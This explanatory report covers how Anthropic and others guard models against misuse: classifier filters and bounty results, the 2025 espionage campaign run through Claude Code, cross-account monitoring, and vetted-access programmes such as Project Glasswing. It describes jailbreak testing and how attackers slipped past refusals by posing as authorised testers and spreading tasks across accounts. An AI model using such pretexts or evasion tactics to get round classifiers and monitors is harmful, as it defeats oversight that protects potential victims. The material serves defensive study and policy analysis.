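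Several slower measures back up the filters. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over stored conversations to detect jailbreaks. It also pays specialist firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. When staff find a serious jailbreak, they use a language model to generate many variations on it and retrain the filter on these, aiming to finish within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions from some filters, and Anthropic continues to monitor how they use the exemptions.

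### What the 2025 tests found

In an automated test, Sharma and colleagues tried thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only its trained refusals, the model gave harmful answers to 86% of them. With the classifier filters added, the figure fell to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

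For the human test, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitting 113 reports. No report got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got answers in full detail to more than five.

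These two sets of results describe different systems, and combining them would describe a better filter than anyone had tested. The prototype that survived thousands of hours of attack refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so no company could have sold it. The later version, with few false positives, had been tested only against automated attacks when the paper came out. In the paper's comparison on a sample of the human testers' prompts, a related low-refusal version did better than the prototype, but the testers had not designed those prompts to defeat that version.

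A public trial in February 2025 helped to fill this gap. Over seven days, 339 people spent around 3,700 hours trying to get a model guarded by filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Some conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real novice could find out only by trying the instructions, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

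The prototype test also exposed an ordinary bug in the code connected to the output classifier. One report looked like a complete success until the researchers found that the system had continued to send up to 128 tokens after the classifier correctly flagged the answer.

### A cheaper successor

When a filter raises computing costs by nearly a quarter, a company has a strong reason to use it only on its most dangerous models. The old design also judged the question and the answer separately, so an attacker could try to make each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used 50% more computing power than the filters it replaced.

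To reduce the computing power needed, they checked the traffic in stages. A lightweight classifier examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing power, which makes the decision. False alarms from the first classifier are acceptable even if they are quite frequent, because each one uses some computing power but doesn't lead to a refusal.

In the final system, a linear probe does the first check, which takes little compute, by calculating a weighted sum of the model's activations. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. If the score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier and adds the two results, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the two tend to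 make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a weakness as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
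| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that running it on Claude Opus 4 traffic adds roughly 1% to compute, so compute is no longer much of an argument against filtering.

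The false-positive results are good, but the improvement looks smaller in the newer comparison than in the figure Anthropic reports. Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. In the newer comparison, the final design's rate is only about a third lower than the old design's, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

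The gain in robustness is harder to establish, because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the final system had been no better than the old filters, they would have found between three and four on average in that many attempts, but one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that testers find weaknesses at random and at a steady rate, which is a simplification. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between tests. In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

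### Why most alarms are false

When harmful requests are rare, a filter can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones, even if its false positive rate is a fraction of a percent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, for a total of 100. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. More than 99% of the flagged requests would be harmless.

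If a second check looks only at the flagged requests and keeps 95% of the true alarms but only 1% of the false ones, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half the alarms are now real, and a small team could review all of them in a day, but about 10 harmful requests get through instead of 5.

The example assumes that every request is plainly harmful or harmless, that error rates are the same for all topics and users, and that attackers don't adapt. It also assumes that the second check can correct the first one's mistakes. If the same innocent words trigger both classifiers, the second will keep far more than 1% of the false alarms. It therefore helps that the probe and the separate classifier in the 2026 system make different mistakes.

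The assumed 1% is close to what Anthropic's system achieves. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. At 10 million requests a day, those rates would still mean 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. If harmful requests are nearly as rare as in the example, almost all of those refusals would affect people with legitimate questions, like the student asking about antibiotic resistance.

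A single flag is therefore a reasonable ground for withholding one answer, but a very poor reason to suspend an account or call the police. Repeated flags on one account are much stronger evidence of misuse, because someone searching for a jailbreak will usually need many attempts, while most ordinary users would rarely trigger the filter. A working microbiologist, however, might trigger it every week.

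### How outsiders judge a filter

The best way to test a filter is to have people try to break it. In red teaming, a developer recruits testers to attack its system before or after release, while a bug bounty pays anyone who reports a serious weakness. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic ran a bounty on its filters by using them to guard Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then made the bounty permanent. The bounty revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company says it found remedies. A bounty also gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it instead of selling it.

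The results of both methods depend on who the testers are, how hard they try and the rules they work under. Participants in the 2025 bounty earned money as soon as an answer was half as detailed as one from an unguarded model, so they had little reason to look for anything better. Many of the highest-scoring reports came from testers who had reworded a question until it was almost harmless, or who had made the model write so much that the expected terms appeared somewhere. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the filter. The developer also chooses the questions, sets the pay and decides what to publish.

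Government testers have less of a stake in the outcome. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested versions of both generations of Anthropic's classifiers. It has also published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse and a template for developers to follow. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* covers how to use the results in deciding whether to release a model. If testers needed 30 hours to find a weakness, the decision also requires an estimate of how many people would make that effort and what they could do afterwards.

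Developers can set out this reasoning in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds. An inability case rests on the inability argument that Brundage described, which Anthropic could no longer make with confidence for Opus 4. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model may be capable of causing harm and argues that the safeguards are sufficient. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical model. It begins with the claim that releasing the model with its safeguards won't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold, then breaks this down into smaller, testable claims. For a biology filter, these might be that the testers were at least as skilled as the likely attackers, and that the developer would notice a new jailbreak and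 repair the filter in time.

The main benefit of a safety case is that critics can see which claim is weakest. But it doesn't make the numbers in it more certain, and the number of people who would attempt a biological attack is especially hard to estimate. A safety case is also much less useful to the public if only the company that wrote it reviews it.

### What a filter is worth if people can still get past it

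Computer Weekly reported that AISI had found a way round every system it tested, although the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Several hours of expert work would not deter a well-organised group, but it could be a serious obstacle for a lone novice, the person the ASL-3 threshold describes.

Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of why a filter that lets some harmful answers through could still help. They imagine a weapon that takes many steps to make. Based on their most successful tester's results, they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the attacker needed a detailed answer for every step, the chance of getting them all would be about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. But the model treats the steps as independent. A universal jailbreak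 is dangerous because once it works on one question, it will probably work on the next. An attacker can also ask the same question again. The researchers call the model illustrative, and it should not be treated as a precise estimate.

Getting past the filter can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attack methods affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. A novice often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so this loss of accuracy is a form of protection. However, the loss varies a good deal between attacks, and attackers will look for methods that reduce accuracy less.

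It is unclear how much harm the filters on Opus 4 prevented in 2025. The laboratory trial found that models from that summer did not dramatically help novices, so Anthropic may have been guarding against a danger that its model did not yet pose. Starting early still had some value, because the company could find and fix faults in the filters before it needed them for more capable models.

The protection is weakest after someone shares a working jailbreak. The first person may have spent 30 hours finding it, but everyone who copies it can get past the filter with little effort until the developer retrains the classifier. The speed of repair therefore matters about as much as the difficulty of the original attack. Anthropic aims to make the repair within days to weeks, while *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* allows a month, which it describes as an arbitrary placeholder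 for the time a developer would need.

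## The 2025 espionage campaign: a system built by its users

The filters that Anthropic launched with Opus 4 guarded against biological weapons. Four months later, in September 2025, the company discovered that hackers were using Claude for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs by itself. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

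### How the work was divided

The attackers built their own scaffold around Claude Code. A human operator entered a target, and the scaffold split the job into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, which carried them out with ordinary open-source security tools. The scaffold also tracked the results and moved the attack from one stage to the next. Operators stepped in to approve the start of a break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

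Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its summary for general readers, the company writes that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. A day after publishing the summary, it corrected the stated peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The 80 to 90% does not include building the scaffold. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the scaffold and that this was the hardest part. Operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret. The campaign is better evidence that AI can multiply the output of skilled hackers than that it can replace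 them. Klein thought the same work would have taken about ten people without AI.

### Detection and response

The attackers got past Claude's trained refusals by posing as security professionals doing authorised tests. They also spread the work over many accounts and disguised where they were connecting from. LaCasse writes in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that Anthropic would have flagged the attackers earlier if it had known they were in China.

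In December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified under oath about the detection (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, when an automated system raised an alert and human investigators took over. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also shared technical evidence with partners, including other AI developers, and improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. Two weeks is long compared with the few hours Claude needed for a stage of an attack, though it may be a respectable time for finding well-resourced spies.

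### What outsiders doubted

Many security researchers found the report lacking in detail. In particular, it contained no "indicators of compromise", traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that without them, other organisations can't check whether the same group attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. This helps those recipients but not other potential victims.

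Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. Graham's testimony answered this only in part. He conceded that the attackers used no fundamentally new techniques and said the gain was in speed and scale. The Stack reported that the computer scientist Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in how lawmakers see AI risk, which is a good reason to want independent evidence but doesn't show that its account is false.

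The attribution to China is also hard to check. Graham cited the attackers' network infrastructure, their choice of targets and their working hours, which fitted Chinese lunch breaks and public holidays. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues cyberattacks, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model, and suggested they might have wanted people to notice. Attackers can fake working hours, so the attribution depends mostly on technical evidence that Anthropic has not published, but the lesson for governance is the same whoever the attackers were.

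### Where the developer's control ended

Anthropic supplied the model, the filters, the accounts and Claude Code. The attackers supplied the orchestration software, the choice of targets, the hidden network and the people who approved each stage. By Sun and colleagues' definitions, they had assembled a new AI system with Claude as one component. Anthropic could test its own product before release, but it couldn't have tested a system it didn't know existed.

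Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, tried to identify what made the group unusual. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100, although it used only 30 known attack techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users used about as many, and several low-risk users used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the scaffold, which chained the techniques together, set the group apart. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one group and on a score that Anthropic designed.

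It is less clear whether the danger came from frontier capability. Graham thought the attackers probably chose Claude for its advanced coding and its ability to act over many steps, but that many models might soon be good enough. Later cases support him. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same method has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that public software now reproduces much of the scaffold. The report's cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not its most capable ones, Fable and Mythos. Frontier capability may explain the timing of this campaign, but rules that applied only to the most capable models would have missed the later attacks.

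### Monitoring across requests and accounts

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that asking for help to find one's own security weaknesses should trigger an instant flag, but honest security teams ask for this every day. The individual tasks in the espionage campaign looked legitimate, and investigators saw the pattern only when they considered the tasks together. Monitoring an account over time was therefore more useful than filtering single messages. Filters are still useful when a single request is plainly harmful, and Anthropic now blocks requests for ransomware on its most capable models.

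A monitor can look for patterns within one long session. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested an activation probe that ran throughout coding sessions, using attacks from an outside red team covering 88 harmful behaviours. Before monitoring, 77 of these behaviours had at least one successful attack that wasn't flagged. With the probe, the number fell to 16. Long sessions also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, and some of the harmless sessions in the study ran to a million tokens.

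But an attacker with many accounts can keep every session unremarkable. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this problem, which works as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. A second program turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses it to group the request with similar ones from any account.
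3. If the request looks suspicious enough, or if enough weaker signals have built up in its group, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to block the request.

Several requests that each look slightly odd can together trigger a review. The program compares a new request with a summary of each group rather than with every past conversation, so the delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

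Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns, while a standard monitor with the same false positive rate caught 55%. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Unexpectedly, it helped against ordinary jailbreaks too, because people searching for a jailbreak tend to try variations of the same prompt from different accounts.

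These results are promising, but the monitor isn't ready to block requests on a large public service. It wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations in that test, and its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. A company could use the alerts to decide what its investigators read first, but it would still need to keep users' conversations long enough to compare them, as Anthropic does for 30 days with Fable 5. Stolen access is also a problem because an attacker's requests can come from a legitimate customer's account, as they did in a 2026 case where attackers used a victim's key to an AI service for about three weeks.

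### Gains that don't come from the model

The attackers' scaffold illustrates a wider problem for rules that rely on testing a model before release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and GovAI (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for capability improvements that don't come from a better base model. They describe three main sources of these gains.

*Inference gains* come from using more compute at test time, as the high-compute version of o3 does, to let the model reason for longer or to produce many answers and combine them. With one such method, a small open-weight Qwen model performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. This weakens any safety plan that depends on closed models staying well ahead of models anyone can download.

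*Systems gains* come from tools, scaffolds and elaborate prompts. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a software flaw unknown to defenders. Goemans and colleagues also cite the espionage campaign as an example. Building a good scaffold costs far less than training a frontier model, and anyone can copy the design once it is public.

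*Asset gains* come from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data on software flaws or a government's private range for practising cyberattacks. This source of gains is the least certain because outsiders can't measure the effect, but few organisations hold such assets.

A developer can partly allow for these gains in its tests. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone could get the model to do with given resources and time, instead of looking for its absolute limit. The developer could then repeat the tests when users discover better methods. This would have been useful in 2025, when the relevant comparison was between Claude alone and Claude used by a funded team with months to build software around it.

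### Four further levels of governance

Since no developer can anticipate every scaffold, Goemans and colleagues propose governing more than the model.

**System governance** places some responsibility on companies that build products on models developed by others. If a coding assistant is significantly more capable than its base model, its provider should test it and add safeguards, with help from the model's developer. This approach could work for legitimate businesses, including those that publish tools for security testing. It would not have restrained the espionage group, which had no reason to comply.

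**Entity governance** covers the whole organisation. California's SB 53 takes this approach to large developers. It includes reporting channels, safety teams and rules about who must review a risky change. A company could, for instance, require a new review before it lets a model reason for much longer. Governments could go further and require registration or authorisation.

**Agent governance** concerns what people delegate to AI agents and how agents interact with one another. Possible measures include limits on what an agent can access, an identifier for each agent and common rules for how agents communicate. Identifiers that the attackers could not remove or forge might have helped Anthropic connect the scattered tasks.

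Under **cloud governance**, companies that rent out computing power could verify customers' identities, scan selected activity for signs of misuse or look for unusual patterns of computation. This would have added little in the 2025 case, because Anthropic already had the requests on its own service. It would help more if the same group ran an open-weight model on rented servers, where no developer would be monitoring its use. But monitoring is also hardest there, because the provider may have no lawful or technical way to inspect a customer's private workload. Heavy computation alone is weak evidence of misuse, so Goemans and colleagues suggest combining it with other signals before anyone looks at selected logs.

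They raise two objections to their own argument. One is that the base model still limits what a scaffold can do, and most of the impressive examples, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They accept this and still want models to be governed. But they reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best systems remain ahead. The spread of the 2025 methods to lone individuals supports that reply.

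The other objection is that the alternatives are premature or unworkable. Entity rules can turn into box-ticking, system rules would have to cover a huge variety of companies, and cloud monitoring faces legal, technical and commercial obstacles. Goemans and colleagues answer that governments should prepare before model-level rules have clearly failed. This justifies research and trials, but only weakly supports imposing all four levels now. Monitoring by developers has the strongest case for priority because it has already stopped a real campaign.

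### Finding the few systems that matter

Most products built on frontier models, such as language-learning apps and customer service agents, don't extend what the models can do. Goemans and colleagues think it may be neither feasible nor useful to impose frontier safety practices on these products, but they admit that finding the exceptions is difficult.

The most direct method is to give the product and its underlying model the same tests and see how much the product adds. A model developer usually can't do this for every customer, because it doesn't have their software. It could start with products designed for cybersecurity, coding or AI research, and watch public leaderboards for agents that do much better than their underlying model.

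The developer has to judge private systems by how they behave. Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill and number of attack techniques were weak indicators of risk. So was the choice of product, since 80% of the banned users had used Claude Code. Activity inside a live network was more informative. The 54 users who used Claude to help them move from one compromised machine to others had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues expect such activity to become common, so Anthropic is also developing ways to detect long chains of actions taken without human involvement and attacks in which the AI chooses the next step.

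A professional security tester's system may show all of these signs, so the developer also needs to know who the customer is. Anthropic now sends riskier dual-use work through a verification programme for defenders. The 2025 attackers succeeded by claiming to be such defenders, so verification has to require evidence that a user can't type into a prompt, such as confirmation from the owner of the network under test.

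## Claude Mythos Preview: access limited to vetted users

In April 2026 Anthropic applied stricter access controls to Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing.

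### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic announced on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would limit access to Claude Mythos Preview to vetted users. In the preceding weeks, it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several Linux flaws to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user account.

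Some evidence came from outside the company. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

Anthropic's own rules did not require it to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to vetted users. *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card, attributes the restriction to the cyber results and not to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The restriction therefore depended on the company's judgement at the time, which is a weaker protection than a rule.

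Anthropic had released Opus 4 behind filters, but it limited access to Mythos Preview because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. Filters are harder to design for cybersecurity than for biological weapons, because a defender often has to build a working attack to prove a flaw is real. Limiting access could only delay such misuse. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

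The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they are worse than Mythos at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting what they find. AISI's result supports the claim about exploitation, the ability that matters most to an attacker.

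### Who was admitted

The launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Participants were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned where possible. According to hugobowne, in *Section 3*, Anthropic also monitored them with probes similar to those it uses against biological misuse.

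In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

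### What the partners found and fixed

After a month, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison favours Mythos Preview, but the two versions contained different code, and Mozilla may have searched one harder than the other.

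Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check either number, because companies often repair their own software without publishing the details.

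In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity entries from notable organisations in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities for June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that the project contributed, but defenders were also using other models.

Repairs have been slower. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company hurried to fix the bugs the model had found. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have fewer people to call on. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

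Anthropic publishes figures for its own scans of open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records that, as of 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629, though a patch protects only the people who install it. Between those dates, the patched share doubled from about 6% to 12%, but the number of reported vulnerabilities without a known patch tripled to nearly 4,500.

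Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, was much harsher. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and called the result a "staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch. The 37,966 findings are also a poor basis for comparison, because most are candidates that Anthropic has never reported to anyone. But even by the more favourable figures, most of the reported flaws remain unpatched.

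Garrity's claims about the quality of the reports are better supported. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total, and the rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also sends some reports without this check, often because maintainers ask for them. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that the project published, it rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Results from one project can't represent all 680, but each false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent fixing a real flaw.

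Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the low number is just as consistent with defenders having found the flaws first.

### OpenAI's route

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available and restricted only certain uses. Verified defenders got fewer refusals through Trusted Access for Cyber. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a demonstration of an attack on a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses and may offer a safer alternative, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, it builds a vulnerable test server and the code to attack it.

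OpenAI also trained cyber-specific models. Botcrawl reported that GPT-5.4-Cyber could help analyse compiled programs without their source code. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was the most permissive model in the range. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes a limited preview with stronger identity checks and account controls. At first, only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use it. Anti-Abuse describes Daybreak as an OpenAI offering that gives defenders access to GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised tasks.

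The Decoder judged GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly equal to Mythos on cyberattack benchmarks. OpenAI presented it as less restrictive than ordinary GPT-5.5, but not smarter, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. If both accounts are right, the public was already using a model with underlying abilities similar to those of Mythos, and OpenAI was relying on filters where Anthropic relied on limiting access. OpenAI's approach served ordinary customers sooner, but anyone with a good jailbreak could get at those abilities. With Mythos Preview, an attacker first had to get hold of an approved account.

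The two companies' approaches have since converged. Anthropic now sells capable models with what its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls conservative cyber safeguards, and relaxes them for approved users. These users can also get Mythos 5.1 (a successor to Mythos Preview) and later Mythos models. This arrangement began on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

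### From application to revocation

The merged programme has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out as follows.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
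| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An administrator applies on behalf of an organisation, and approval doesn't carry over to its other accounts. Individuals must show a physical government-issued identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.

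Applicants then describe their security work. Those applying for the Red Team tier must also provide evidence, such as professional certifications, a public record of discovered flaws or a redacted report from an earlier test. In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test in advance. This is a clear improvement on 2025, when a false claim in a prompt was enough. But applicants still provide this confirmation themselves, and Anthropic's published requirements don't include separate confirmation from the target's owner for each test.

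The contract bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model in its work for clients. Those clients may receive finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed, but they may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

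Once access begins, Anthropic normally retains users' data and has people review automated warnings. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it finds activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation for the Specialized tier, which existing Glasswing members are joining.

### Access for biologists

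None of these tiers loosens the biology safeguards, which Anthropic handles separately through the exemptions it introduced with Opus 4. The separation makes sense because Anthropic can't tell from someone's record of finding software flaws whether they work in a properly supervised laboratory.

The case for giving defenders a head start is also weaker in biology. On average, maintainers took two weeks to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. The main reason to exempt biologists is therefore to let useful research continue. More precise filters can also do this without requiring users to identify themselves, as Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 did for many ordinary questions.

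### How access control can fail

Reports appeared in April that unauthorised people had accessed Mythos Preview. The AI Track mentions an investigation into the reported access. The investigation alone doesn't confirm that the access happened, and neither the identity of the people nor any harmful use has been established. The reports are therefore not enough to conclude that the model leaked to attackers or that the controls held.

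The most obvious danger is a stolen account, because the thief also gains the owner's trusted access. Anthropic requires Defense users to replace API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to a model, at least every seven days. Under that rule, the attackers in the case described earlier, who used a victim's key for three weeks, would have had to steal a new one. From 15 December, the programme will ban long-lived keys and require login methods that resist phishing. Coinlive reported that OpenAI made advanced account security compulsory for individual members from 1 June.

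Sharing is harder to stop with technical measures. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work. The higher tiers limit the number of users and admit only members of the team named in the application.

Contractors create a further weakness because a careful bank may hire a careless testing firm. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to apply in their own name. Its Red Team rules also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, which make insider theft harder. However, organisations attest to these controls themselves, and a dishonest employee with a legitimate account may look like a colleague doing authorised work.

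Stored records help investigators tell the two apart, but organisations with an existing exemption from data retention can use the programme internally with no retention. They may have good reasons to protect confidential code, but investigators would have less to examine after an incident.

### Who gets served first

By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The title reflects the complaint that two private companies were deciding who would get an advantage in defending themselves. The first to get access included some of the world's richest technology firms, some of which sell security products, while their smaller competitors had to wait.

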